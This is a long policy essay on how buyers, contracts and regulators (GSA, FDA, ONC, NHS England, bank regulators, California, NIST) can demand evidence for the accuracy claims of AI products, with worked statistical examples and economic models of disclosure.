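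Buyers often write a weaker test by copying the advertised percentage into the contract. Suppose the contract requires a product to get at least 99 of 100 invoices right. A product that gets 2% of invoices wrong, twice the promised rate, would pass about 40% of the time. The stricter test takes about 141 hours of checking, which is hard to justify for a small purchase but easy to justify for an agency that processes millions of invoices.

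The monthly check is a service level, a standard that the vendor has to keep meeting. Software contracts commonly have one for uptime, but a product can be online 99.9% of the time and still misread one invoice in ten. In this example, the monthly check favours the vendor when the evidence is unclear. If the vendor's true error rate is 1%, it will lose its fee by chance in about 3% of months. If the true rate is 3%, it will lose its fee in about 80% of months. The acceptance test favours the buyer, because the vendor hasn't yet shown that its claim is true.

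Payment by results can reward a vendor for the wrong thing. OMB tells agencies to consider whether their measures match the outcome they want. If an agency pays 50 cents for every invoice that the product handles without a clerk, the vendor earns more when the product refers fewer doubtful invoices to clerks. Deducting $50 for each invoice the product gets wrong would remove that incentive for any invoice it has more than a 1% chance of getting wrong. But the agency can only deduct for errors it finds, so if it checks only a tenth of the invoices, it would have to deduct $500 for each error found to have the same effect.

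### Warranties and disclaimers

A warranty is a promise about the product that entitles the buyer to a remedy if it proves false. Under American sales law, a factual statement such as "99% accurate" can become a warranty if it forms part of the basis of the bargain, even if the vendor never calls it one. Vendors usually guard against this with a term saying that the written contract is the whole agreement, which can exclude anything on a web page or in a sales presentation. Courts also disagree about how far sales law covers software used over the internet. A buyer who cares about a figure should therefore have it written into the contract.

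Vendors' standard terms often disclaim reliability. In its December 2024 terms of use, OpenAI supplied its services "as is", declined to promise that they would be accurate or error-free, and told users not to treat the output as their only source of facts. Those terms were for individuals, and large customers can negotiate their own. Such a disclaimer is reasonable for a general-purpose model, since its developer can't know what people will ask. It is harder to defend when a vendor sells a product for one job and advertises its performance at that job. If a contract both promises a specific error rate and disclaims all warranties, American courts will generally try to enforce the specific promise. A smaller vendor that builds on another company's model takes a risk by making such a promise, because the model's developer may have promised it nothing.

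The value of a warranty also depends on its remedy. Many software contracts limit damages to the fees the customer has paid over some period, often a year. A buyer who pays $20,000 a year for an invoice reader and loses $90,000 to one wrong payment might recover no more than $20,000. After accepting goods, a buyer usually has to prove that they fall short of the contract, so it is better to test them first.

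The US government has long used a standard contract for commercial products in which the seller warrants that they are "fit for use for the particular purpose described in this contract". How well that warranty protects an agency depends on how precisely the contract describes the purpose. If the agency writes only "document processing", it will struggle to show that a system that misreads 3% of invoices breaches the warranty. It has a much stronger case if it writes "reads supplier invoices with no more than 1% wrong, as measured in the acceptance test".

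### The new federal AI clause

GSA, which negotiates contracts for the whole government, has written a standard clause for AI. It published the first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), in March 2026, and that draft covered AI systems in general. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) describes a second draft, issued in June, whose title refers only to data in large language models. The final version took effect on October 19, 2026, as a temporary departure from GSA's regulations, with formal rulemaking to follow.

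The clause gives agencies strong rights to test. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that the government may run automated assessments of a model's truthfulness, safety, bias and anything else it chooses, and may suspend use at any time. According to Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, the government can run its own benchmarks on the system as set up for its users, and the contractor must make best efforts to provide the tools. This avoids relying on a vendor's results for one configuration when the vendor delivers another. In the March draft, GSA also said it need not show vendors its test data, which is firmer than OMB's wording, "should".

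The duties on accuracy are much weaker. A contractor must use "reasonable efforts" to make its model prioritise accuracy when users ask for facts. The March draft had no maximum error rate, acceptance test or accuracy warranty, and published accounts of the final clause mention none. The law firm Wiley, in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), notes that the clause overrides any conflicting terms of service. But a vendor's disclaimer that its output may be wrong may still apply, because it doesn't obviously conflict with a promise to make reasonable efforts. An agency that wants a maximum error rate has to put one in its own order.

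Contractors must also notify the government within seven days of identifying a material change that worsens a model's performance or truthfulness. This rule gives vendors little reason to look for such changes, because a vendor that never retests its product after an update may have nothing to report. Agencies can close this gap by requiring regular tests, which OMB encourages. Will reports that if an agency ends a contract because the vendor breached it, the vendor's liability for the cost of removing the system is limited to 25% of the order's value.

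Before replacing a model, a contractor must make reasonable efforts to give the agency access to the new version alongside the old one, for at least 30 days if the new version is major and 15 if it is minor. The period can be shorter when another company controls the model. The contractor must then pass on that company's notice within five business days and make best efforts to provide the successor when it becomes available. Zava gives a recent example of such a notice. On September 30, 2026, Anthropic gave developers 61 days' notice that it would retire one version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on November 30. After that date, vendors that relied on that version could not roll back to it, regardless of their contract terms.

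Whether 15 or 30 days is enough depends on what the agency has prepared. If it already has 299 labelled invoices that the vendor has never seen, a clerk could check the new model's results on them in about 25 hours. An agency that still has to collect the invoices and agree on the right answers could easily use up the whole period before testing begins.

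## What sector regulators require

In a few industries, vendors need evidence of reliability even if no buyer asks for it. Medicine has the most developed rules. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews test results for most software that detects disease in medical scans before a company may sell it. Regulators in banking, driving and face recognition use other kinds of checks. All these systems, including the FDA's, leave some products out.

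### How the FDA ties evidence to a use

Software is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The FDA infers this intent largely from labels and advertising. A program that measures shapes in CT scans could be a device if a company sells it to find aneurysms, but not if the company sells it to teach anatomy.

The intended use also determines what the manufacturer has to test. Aidoc sells software that moves urgent scans up a radiologist's list. One of its products looks for four problems, including collapsed lungs and large aortic aneurysms. According to a record kept by Innolitics, a consultancy, the product is for patients aged 18 and over, and it flags scans while radiologists go on reading them as usual. Good results at flagging adults' scans wouldn't entitle Aidoc to sell the product for use on children or as a replacement for the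 radiologist.

The amount of evidence the FDA requires depends on the device's risk. Most AI devices go through the 510(k) process, in which the company shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk can use the De Novo process, and the riskiest devices need full premarket approval, usually with clinical trials. FDA staff examine the company's own results and normally don't run the software themselves.

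### What the FDA asks manufacturers to test

The most detailed account of what the agency wants is a draft, FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025). It isn't binding. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that in October 2026 the agency made finishing it a top priority for the next 12 months. Under the draft, the FDA would want manufacturers to:

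- test on patients who resemble the intended ones, in general at different hospitals from those that supplied the training data, and keep the test data away from the developers;
- use several sites, with three in different parts of the United States as an example of what may be enough;
- fix the analysis and the pass mark before the test;
- report measures such as sensitivity and specificity, with confidence intervals, at each alert threshold that a user can choose;
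- break the results down by sex, age, race, ethnicity, severity of disease, hospital and equipment.

The agency generally won't accept a main result that doesn't account for chance. Suppose the pass mark for sensitivity is 80%, and a product finds 85 of 100 cases. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 76% to 91%, so the result isn't enough to show that the product meets the mark. The interval also has to account for multiple scans from the same patient, because they provide less information than the same number of independent scans, just as 30 invoices from one supplier provide less information than 30 independent ones.

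The FDA also warns about software that rejects poor images before analysing them. It gives the example of two skin-disease apps with the same diagnostic model, one of which rejects more photos. Suppose, for illustration, that the model is right on 95% of 900 clear photos and 60% of 100 blurred ones. An app that analyses every photo is 91.5% accurate, while one that rejects the blurred photos is 95% accurate. The second app's diagnoses are no better, and its accuracy is higher only because it gave 100 people no answer. The FDA therefore wants manufacturers to analyse the rejected cases too. A buyer of invoice-reading software has the same reason to limit how many invoices the software may refer to a clerk.

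### One clearance and its numbers

The FDA (2026) cleared another Aidoc product, BriefCase-Triage: CARE Multi-triage CT Body, on January 7, 2026. It looks for 11 conditions in scans of the chest, abdomen and pelvis. According to Innolitics, the company tested it on 1,769 stored scans from six American sites, with 280 scans for each condition. Eleven separate sets of 280 would total 3,080 scans, so many scans must have been used for more than one condition. The results for diverticulitis, an inflammation of the bowel, come from Innolitics' *BriefCase-Triage*.

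| Diverticulitis | Required | Measured | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | over 80% | 98.6% | 95.1% to 99.8% |
| Specificity | over 80% | 98.5% | 94.7% to 99.8% |
| AUROC | over 0.95 | 0.999 | 0.997 to 1 |

These percentages and intervals are consistent with a test of about 145 scans with diverticulitis, of which the software missed two, and 135 without it, of which it flagged two. That means 143 of its 145 flags were right. An ordinary hospital would see a smaller share of correct flags, because far fewer than half of its scans show diverticulitis. If the share were 2%, for example, 1,000 scans would produce about 20 correct flags and 15 false ones, so 57% of flags would be right. At the lower end of the interval for specificity, there would be about 52 false flags, and only about 28% of flags would be right. Aidoc tells customers that a scan its software has moved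 up the queue "most likely belongs there". For diverticulitis, at the assumed 2% rate, the test results suggest that this claim is likely to be true, but it could still be wrong.

Aidoc advertises an average sensitivity of 97% and an average specificity of 98% across the 11 conditions, and AuntMinnie's *Aidoc secures new FDA clearance for CT triage system* repeated both figures for radiologists. The software checks each scan for all 11 conditions. If its mistakes were independent, about 20% of scans with none of the conditions would carry at least one false flag (1 − 0.98^11), compared with the 2% a radiologist might expect from the average specificity. Mistakes probably cluster on difficult scans, which would lower the 20% figure, but a hospital planning its radiologists' time needs the rate per scan, which can't be calculated from an average over conditions.

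Clearance guarantees much less than these results. With 145 positive scans, a product could find only about 87% of them and still have its entire confidence interval above 80%. A2z Radiology AI, a Boston company, won clearance in November 2025 for a product whose figures were closer to that threshold. In a test of 675 cases, its balanced setting caught 89.3% of scans with free air (gas that has escaped into the abdomen) and falsely flagged 11.4% of the others. A stricter setting caught 88.4% and falsely flagged 9.2%, according to Innolitics. The comparison shows that FDA-cleared products can have very different false-alarm rates, and that a hospital can look those rates up. It doesn't show that Aidoc's software is better, because free air and diverticulitis aren't equally hard to find.

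Testing a device on stored scans can't show whether patients get treated sooner, and for some devices the FDA also asks for evidence about the people using them. Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* describes a SpectralMD system that identifies deep burns. The FDA required evidence that users assess burns better with the system than without it, in addition to sensitivity, specificity and subgroup results. Few vendors of office software measure whether people work better with their products, although many sell them as assistants.

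### Updates under a change control plan

A manufacturer that significantly changes a cleared device normally has to make a new submission to the FDA. Since 2022, US law has let manufacturers seek permission for future changes in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) calls for a description of each planned change, the method for developing and testing it, and an assessment of its benefits and risks.

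Suppose a company wants its scan-reading software to work with a new make of scanner. In the plan, it could promise to retrain the model on images from that scanner, test it on 300 scans the developers haven't seen, and release the new version only if the lower confidence limit for sensitivity is at least 90%. If the FDA authorises the plan and the new version passes, the company can release it without another application. It has to document the change and should tell users how the product now performs.

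Under the FDA's December 2024 guidance, which it reissued in August 2025, changes made under the plan must keep the device within its intended use and should generally keep it within the stated medical conditions and patient groups. Adding a twelfth condition to Aidoc's product would therefore probably need a new application. A company that departs from its plan is generally selling an "adulterated and misbranded" device, and the FDA can ask a court to stop it. The agency will consider plans in which software updates itself automatically, but it recommends discussing them with its staff early.

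510k Database's *K252970 BriefCase-Triage* shows that Aidoc's 11-condition product has no such plan, but the database lists one for A2z's product. A company that has no plan, or whose plan doesn't cover a change, can sometimes file a shorter application called a Special 510(k). Innolitics counted 12 Special 510(k)s for AI devices in the second quarter of 2026, including one for a changed mammography model from Lunit.

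Buyers in other fields could ask for the same kind of plan, because it sets the test and the pass mark before anyone knows how the new version will perform. Its weakness is that the manufacturer runs the test. The FDA has approved the method but doesn't see each result before release, and when the company next applies, the agency doesn't intend to re-examine updates that followed the plan.

### Clinical software outside device review

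In 2016 Congress excluded several kinds of health software from the definition of a device, including software for administration, for general wellness, and for storing or displaying records. Software that advises doctors is also excluded if it doesn't analyse images or signals and lets the doctor independently review the basis for its recommendation. In January 2026 the FDA went slightly further, saying it wouldn't enforce device rules against certain advice software that offers a single recommendation, where only one is clinically appropriate.

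AI note-takers generally fall outside regulatory review in the United States because they produce paperwork for a doctor to approve. The exemptions depend on the doctor being able to catch mistakes, which is reasonable when a recommendation comes with its reasons but less so when a summary leaves something out, as Ontario's tests of note-takers showed.

Hospitals also build models for their own use. Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, has argued that Congress should create separate rules for models developed and used in academic medical centres. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that he doesn't want these models regulated as commercial devices or left unregulated.

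### The end of the "source attributes" rule

Until now, a disclosure rule has covered some of the software that the FDA doesn't review. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), a federal agency, certifies electronic records software. Hospitals need certified software to take part in certain Medicare programmes. Since January 2025, certified software that came with a predictive tool has had to show users 31 facts about it, which ONC called source attributes. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists some of them:

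- who built the tool and who paid for it;
- whom it is for, and its known risks;
- which data it learned from;
- how its developer validated it, and how well it performs.

HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) adds that developers had to name uses outside the tool's scope. Under the rule, a hospital considering a tool like Epic's sepsis model, whose first version did poorly in outside tests, could look up how the developer had tested it. ONC set no minimum performance and did not require anyone to test the tool at the hospital buying it.

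In December 2025 the agency proposed to drop these "model card" requirements, along with 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria (ASTP/ONC, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*). According to the law firm Reed Smith, it did so because nobody had shown that the cards were clinically useful and because the White House wanted less regulation of AI. *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the final rule of October 2026 removes only 14 criteria. But *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) confirms that it still drops the model card requirements. Developers also no longer have to apply risk management to these tools. The $1.55 billion is the expected saving from the whole rule, so it doesn't show what the cards cost.

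ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), published on October 28, takes effect on December 27, with a few amendments following on January 1. As of early December 2026, the disclosure duty therefore remains in force for about three more weeks. After that, a hospital that wants that information will have to ask for it in its contract.

ONC's first reason is a fair criticism of the 31-item list, since a busy doctor would never open most of the items. It is a weaker reason for removing the few items on validation and performance, because those help the hospital's purchasing staff more than its doctors. The rule had also been in force for less than a year when ONC proposed to end it.

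### NHS England's rules for note-taking software

The same AI scribe can count as office software in the United States and as a medical device in England. Under NHS England's April 2025 guidance, software that only transcribes is probably not a medical device. If it uses generative AI to summarise a consultation, the supplier should register it with the medicines and devices regulator in at least the lowest risk class.

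The supplier also needs a clinical safety case, a document that sets out what could go wrong and how the supplier has reduced the risk. The hospital or surgery has to prepare its own, because the way staff use the product may create hazards. It must also assess data protection, and clinicians have to check each note before relying on it.

Manufacturers and suppliers do most of the checking. Manufacturers of devices in the lowest class declare their own compliance, and in January 2026 NHS England opened a register on which scribe suppliers certify themselves. The guidance sets no maximum error rate, so a surgery learns that a supplier has considered invented or missing details but may not learn how often they occur. Ontario's procurement agency relied on similar declarations, and the products it approved still made errors.

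### Banks and the models they buy

American bank regulators hold the user of a model responsible for validating it. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance, known as SR 11-7, on models that banks use for decisions such as granting loans or valuing assets. Under the guidance, someone who didn't build the model and has no stake in its approval should validate it for the bank's particular use. That person should check the theory and data behind it, monitor its performance over time, and compare its predictions with what happened.

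Suppose a bank buys a credit model that predicts that 2% of a group of 5,000 borrowers, or about 100, will default within a year. If 150 default, chance is a poor explanation, because it would rarely produce many more than 120. The vendor's national figures may still be accurate, since the bank's borrowers might work in one struggling industry, which would make the model wrong for this bank even if it works well elsewhere.

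A bank that buys a model is still responsible for it. Under SR 11-7, the bank was to ask the vendor for evidence of how it developed and tested the model, and then check the model against the bank's own results. Regulators accepted that vendors often keep their code secret, but expected the bank to rely more on testing the outputs and to have a plan in case the vendor withdrew the model. Bank examiners could then review the bank's work.

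In April 2026 the regulators replaced SR 11-7 with shorter guidance that lets banks match their effort to the risk. It keeps the ideas of independent challenge and of validating purchased models, and is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The regulators left out generative AI and AI agents on the grounds that they are new and changing quickly. The guidance therefore covers a large bank's loan model but not a chatbot that summarises the same loan file, although general rules on safe banking still apply to both. Lenders that aren't banks were never covered. The guidance isn't binding, but bank examiners are familiar with it.

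### Waymo's crash record and Tesla's product names

Waymo, the driverless taxi company, publishes one of the best-supported reliability figures of any AI vendor. Fortune reported in November 2026 that, according to Waymo's own analysis, its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June. Waymo has to report crashes to federal regulators, so outsiders can check much of its crash count. The human baseline is harder to check because people don't report every crash.

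The same month, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there had been no collisions or injuries. It paused its driverless freeway rides nationwide but continued city rides. According to Carscoops, Waymo had also issued two safety recalls by November 30, one of which did not yet have a fix.

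The 82% figure is consistent with the freeway problems. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public only in November 2025, so most of its miles were on city streets. If 5% of the miles had been on freeways, and human crash rates were the same on both kinds of road, an 86% reduction in crashes on streets would produce the overall 82% even with no reduction on freeways. The figure also counts only crashes with injuries, so it leaves out serious errors such as driving into a closed lane without hitting anyone.

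Even this record is too short to establish much about deaths. By the rule of three, 270 million miles without a death would support only the claim that the rate is at most about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, which is close to the national rate of around 1.2 for human drivers.

A company needs state permits to carry passengers without a driver in California, and it must specify the roads and conditions in which its cars will operate. The state could therefore withdraw permission for freeways but still allow driving on city streets. Software that assists a human driver needs no such permit, and no federal agency approves it before sale. Tesla's "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were driver-assistance software, so California's Department of Motor Vehicles challenged their names as misleading advertising.

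In December 2025 California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted a judge's finding that the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving" had misled customers, since the cars needed a driver's constant attention. It threatened to suspend Tesla's licence to sell cars in the state for 30 days. Tesla had already added "(Supervised)" to "Full Self-Driving", and in February 2026 the department announced that the company had also stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and would keep its licence. Tesla sued to overturn the finding.

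The department didn't have to measure how often the software failed, because a name that implies the car drives itself is false if the driver must always be ready to take over, even if failures are rare. The remedy changed only the wording, so Tesla's customers now know more clearly that they have to watch the road, but they have no more information about how often they will have to intervene.

### How NIST tests face recognition

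Face recognition software can wrongly match photos of two different people (a false match) or fail to match two photos of the same person (a missed match). The software scores the similarity of each pair, and raising the threshold for a match reduces false matches but increases missed ones. NIST therefore fixes the false match rate and reports the missed match rate, which prevents a vendor from quoting each rate at whichever threshold makes it look best. For example, NIST might set each product's threshold so that one in a million comparisons between different people produces a false match, then publish the share of same-person pairs that the product misses.

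Developers send their face recognition software to NIST, which tests it on large collections of photos the developers haven't seen. NIST reports separate results for different kinds of photo, such as visa photos, police mugshots and border camera photos. Visa photos are evenly lit and show the person looking straight ahead. A traveller glancing away from a webcam is much harder to recognise, so a product that rarely misses a match on visa photos can miss many more at a border kiosk.

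Error rates also differ between groups of people. In a 2019 study of 189 algorithms, NIST found that false-match rates often varied by a factor of 10 to more than 100 between groups. With visa-type photos, the rates tended to be highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, although several Chinese algorithms did well on East Asian faces. Rates of missed matches varied much less. If a product averages one false match in a million and one group's rate is 100 times higher, two different people in that group have a one in 10,000 chance of being falsely matched. The algorithms have improved greatly since then, and NIST now publishes figures by group for individual products.

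How the buyer uses a product matters as much as the product itself. A false match rate of one in a million is easily low enough for unlocking a phone. But if police compare one photo with a million others at the same threshold, they have about a 63% chance of getting at least one false match, even if the person they want isn't in the collection.

NIST's tests are voluntary, and no general federal law requires companies to take them before selling face recognition. Washington State requires vendors that supply its public agencies to let outsiders test the software for accuracy and for differences in performance between groups. The FTC could also compare IntelliVision's advertising with NIST's public rankings. But NIST tests algorithms, not finished products, so a police force still has to consider its cameras, its match threshold and the officer who reviews the result.

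### What the sectors have in common

| Field | What triggers the duty | What the company must show | Who checks | What escapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US medical devices | A medical intended use | Performance at that use | FDA, usually before sale | Most note-takers, much advice to doctors |
| Note-taking in the NHS | Use by an NHS body | A safety case and, for summaries, device registration | Mostly the supplier and the NHS body | Plain transcription, from the device rules |
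| US banks | Use of a model in the business | That the model suits the bank's use | Independent validators, then examiners | Generative AI, lenders that aren't banks |
| Driverless cars in California | Driving without a human | Safety on the stated roads | State regulators | Driver assistance |
| US face recognition | No general federal duty | Both error rates, if the vendor takes part | NIST | Any vendor that stays away |

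In each field, the most useful evidence concerns a specific use, such as detecting diverticulitis in adults, assessing one bank's borrowers, driving on city streets or matching visa photos. The EU's AI Act similarly ties its accuracy duties to listed high-risk uses. The FDA and NIST also distinguish between types of error, because a missed illness and a false alarm cause different harm.

Outside review tends to be stricter when the possible harm is greater, but not consistently. The FDA demands more for a device that could kill a patient than for one that reorders a list, and a driverless car needs a permit that a driver-assistance system doesn't. Yet American vendors of face recognition software don't have to submit it to NIST's test, even though a false match can lead to a wrongful arrest. Regulators usually ask for less when a person is supposed to check the software's output before it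 can cause harm, but they seldom require evidence that the person catches the errors.

### General-purpose models

Rules based on a product's intended use largely don't apply to general-purpose models, which have no single intended use. A company that sells an app for diagnosing rashes is probably making a medical device, but the developer of the chatbot model it uses isn't necessarily making one just because the model can discuss a rash. The sector rules therefore work quite well for vendors of finished products but badly for the developers who supply them.

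Aidoc built its 11-condition product on what it calls a foundation model, a large model meant to serve many purposes, but it had to report results for each condition. That is manageable for 11 conditions. At 280 scans per finding, testing 1,000 possible findings would take up to 280,000 scans, and a chatbot's users can invent new tasks faster than anyone could test them.

The FDA is looking for another method for medical devices that use generative AI, and in August 2026 it published a discussion paper on them (FDA 2026). The paper proposes sorting devices by how independently they act and how much harm a wrong output could do. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* calls this approach "competency-based". *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, supports both measures but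 asks the FDA to refine them. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports doubts about the agency's authority over software that can do a doctor's work.

If testing competency means something like examining a doctor, the FDA would sample a model's work and infer how well it will do on the rest. Medical boards do this with people, whose abilities are related in ways examiners understand fairly well. The inference is less safe for AI models, because benchmark results are a poor guide to the error rate on a particular job. A competency test might be a sensible condition for using a model in a clinic, but a vendor that advertises a reliability figure for reading mammograms would still have to test the model on mammograms.

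## Which claims should need evidence, and from whom

Under advertising law, a vendor needs evidence because it has made a claim. Under medical device rules, it needs evidence because of what its product is for. A lawmaker writing a general rule for AI products could start from either idea and require evidence for:

- every objective claim about how well a product does a job, which is roughly the American reasonable-basis rule;
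- numerical and comparative claims only;
- every objective claim, plus the fitness for a job that a vendor implies by marketing to a profession;
- high-stakes uses, whether or not the vendor claims anything.

The table shows which of five products would need evidence under each rule, assuming the list of high-stakes uses includes writing medical notes and deciding which patients to see first.

| Product | Every objective claim | Numbers and comparisons | Claims plus marketing to a profession | High-stakes uses |
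|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice reader, "99% accurate" | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Legal research tool, "hallucination-free" | Yes | Unclear | Yes | No |
| Medical note-taker, "highly accurate" | Depends on context | No | Yes | Yes |
| Chatbot "for clinicians", no accuracy claim | Rarely | No | Yes | For listed uses |
| General chatbot that a hospital uses to rank patients by urgency | No | No | No | Yes |

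### How each rule would work

A rule for numbers and comparisons would be the easiest to enforce, because officials could search advertisements for percentages and for words such as "better". Oh found that the share of research abstracts making one such comparison, a claim of "state-of-the-art" results, often exceeds 30% at major AI conferences. Oh argues that researchers could match their wording to their evidence without running new experiments. A vendor could do the same by replacing "the best model for contracts" with "first by average score on this benchmark". But a rule for numbers and comparisons would give vendors even more reason to replace figures with adjectives.

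A rule for every objective claim would also cover "hallucination-free" and other promises without numbers. A vendor could still avoid the rule by switching to a word like "trustworthy".

Adding marketing aimed at a profession would close much of that gap. A doctor who sees a product named for clinicians and open only to them could reasonably infer that somebody had tested it on clinical work. The FTC's July 2026 proposal on AI accuracy inferred too much when it treated the industry's general marketing as a promise of the best possible answers, because nobody could test a promise about every possible question. A vendor can test a specific claim such as "drafts discharge summaries for nurses", so the duty to substantiate should cover the tasks that a vendor shows a profession in its examples and demonstrations.

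The case for requiring vendors to provide results is strongest when an error harms someone who didn't choose the product. A patient or a job applicant can't avoid a badly documented tool that a hospital or an employer bought. A mandatory rule also covers general chatbots, whose developers may never have mentioned the task they are being used for.

But companies can also escape a mandatory rule if its scope is unclear. Kuehnert and colleagues contrast open-ended disclosure forms with New York City's Local Law 144, which specifies what to measure. Employers that use automated hiring tools must commission an independent bias audit and publish a summary. The summary includes an impact ratio, which is the rate at which the tool selects one group divided by the rate for the most-selected group (20% against 25% gives 0.8). But the law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human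 judgement, and in practice employers decide whether theirs do. In a 2024 study, Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18.

A combination of rules is probably best. Vendors should need evidence for every objective claim and for the tasks they demonstrate when marketing to a profession. For a short, precise list of high-stakes uses, they should need results regardless of how they market the product. For other products sold for a specified job, it would be enough for the vendor to publish an error rate or state that it hasn't measured one. Even that may be unnecessary, depending on what buyers infer when a vendor doesn't mention error rates.

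### When buyers treat silence as bad news

Two economists argued in 1981 that sellers will disclose their quality even if no law requires it. Suppose five vendors sell invoice readers with error rates of 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5%, and none publishes its rate. Buyers assume the average, 3%, so the vendors at 1% and 2% gain by publishing. Buyers then expect an average of 4% from the three silent vendors, so the vendor at 3% publishes too. That raises the expected rate for the last two to 4.5%, so the vendor at 4% also publishes. Only the vendor at 5% stays silent, and buyers infer from its silence that it is the worst.

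Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, showed that even a monopolist would disclose its product's quality. In his example, a seller of boxes of apples can't lie but can be vague. If the seller promises "at least six apples", buyers should assume exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. A seller can always reveal its true quality and get what the product is worth, so it never accepts less. Since buyers won't pay more on average than the goods are worth, no seller can get more either. By the same reasoning, a buyer should learn almost nothing from a vendor's claim of "up to 98% accuracy".

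The argument depends on conditions that the market for AI products often doesn't meet. Grossman assumed that anyone could check a seller's statement after the sale at no cost. Checking a claim of "under 1%" takes at least 299 cases, and few buyers will do it. If they don't, a bad vendor can advertise the same figure as a good one, and publishing no longer sets the good vendor apart. A law against unsupported claims also lets buyers learn more from a vendor's silence, because it stops bad vendors from publishing invented numbers.

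Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) models a salesman who can conceal any of several pieces of data about a product but can't misreport them. If communication is free and buyers can detect that he is withholding something, they respond with "extreme skepticism" and he discloses everything. In another version of the model, he reports the most favourable data and withholds the rest. A vendor that has run eight benchmarks and publishes three is like the salesman in this second version, because the buyer doesn't know about the other five.

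Buyers also have to know that the vendor has the information. Suppose five more vendors with the same range of error rates join the market but have never tested their products. If the tested vendors at 1%, 2% and 3% publish, the seven silent vendors have an average error rate of about 3.4%. The tested vendors at 4% and 5% do better by staying silent, because buyers can't distinguish them from vendors that haven't tested. A vendor that suspects its product is poor also has a reason not to test it.

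Finally, buyers have to notice what a vendor hasn't disclosed and draw the right conclusion. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports an experiment in which participants with private information could choose whether to share it, and they revealed good news and withheld bad news. Many of the recipients weren't sceptical enough about what they hadn't been told, unless they got repeated feedback. A company that buys an invoice reader every few years gets very little such feedback.

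Some buyers never consider that a product might have a problem. *Information Disclosure and Consumer Awareness* (Li, Peitz and Zhao, 2014) models a monopolist and finds that disclosure becomes less likely as the share of such buyers grows. Suppose a vendor quotes each customer a separate price, and everyone would pay $800 if it published its middling error rate. If it publishes nothing, buyers who have never thought about errors pay $1,000, while wary ones assume the worst and pay $500. The vendor therefore earns more by publishing nothing whenever over 60% of buyers have never thought about errors.

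An article on VoxEU, an economics website, concludes that policymakers should help customers "understand the sound of silence". Requiring vendors to write "not measured" where an error rate should be would do this quite directly. It would alert buyers who hadn't thought about errors, and it would separate vendors that hadn't tested from those that had tested and disliked the result. A vendor that had tested could still write "not measured", but that would be a false statement of fact, which existing law covers.

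### Dividing the burden along the supply chain

At least three companies affect the results of the hypothetical invoice reader. A developer trained the underlying model, and the vendor added instructions, a supplier database and checks on totals. The buyer, an accounting firm, decides which documents to feed in and how many doubtful cases its clerks will review. The fairest way to divide responsibility is for each company to hold evidence about the part it controls and the claims it makes.

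| Company | What it controls | What it should be able to show |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training, model versions, retirement dates | Support for its own claims, and known weaknesses |
| Vendor | Instructions, added data, checks, advertising | The finished product's error rate at the advertised job |
| Deploying buyer | Inputs, settings, human review | That its cases fit the vendor's claim and its reviewers catch errors |

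The vendor should provide most of the evidence, because it chose the job, built the finished product and wrote the advertisement. It can also test the product with the least total effort. If 500 customers each spent 25 hours checking the same product, they would use 12,500 hours to learn what the vendor could have found out in 25.

When a product does worse than advertised, the companies can often find the cause by changing one thing at a time. Suppose the vendor claims 0.6% errors, and the accounting firm finds 30 in 1,000 invoices. If the firm reruns the same invoices at the vendor's default settings and gets seven errors, the fault lies with the firm, which had told the product to refer fewer blurred scans to clerks. If the default settings also produce 30 errors, but the previous version of the model produces seven, the fault lies with the vendor, which switched models without retesting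 the product. The vendor may have a complaint against the developer if the developer changed the model without notice.

A buyer that lets the public use an AI product takes on a vendor's duties towards its own customers. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

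### Tasks the developer did not foresee

The developer of a general-purpose model can't test every task vendors will use it for. If a law required such tests, the developer's safest response would be to forbid all untested uses in its terms, which would hurt vendors and their customers. But developers can foresee more uses now than they could a few years ago. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published studies of what people use their chatbots for. A developer can fairly be expected to have test results for the tasks it advertises, and for tasks in high-stakes fields that are common in its own usage data.

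For other tasks, a developer can still give vendors information that only it has, such as how consistent the model is across repeated runs and what kinds of errors the model tends to make. It can also announce changes in advance, pass on reports of serious failures, and allow vendors to publish their own tests. Some vendors told Kuehnert and colleagues that the GovAI form should offer standard entries for widely used models, since "everyone is using GPT". A single entry from the developer could give hundreds of vendors facts they would otherwise have to guess.

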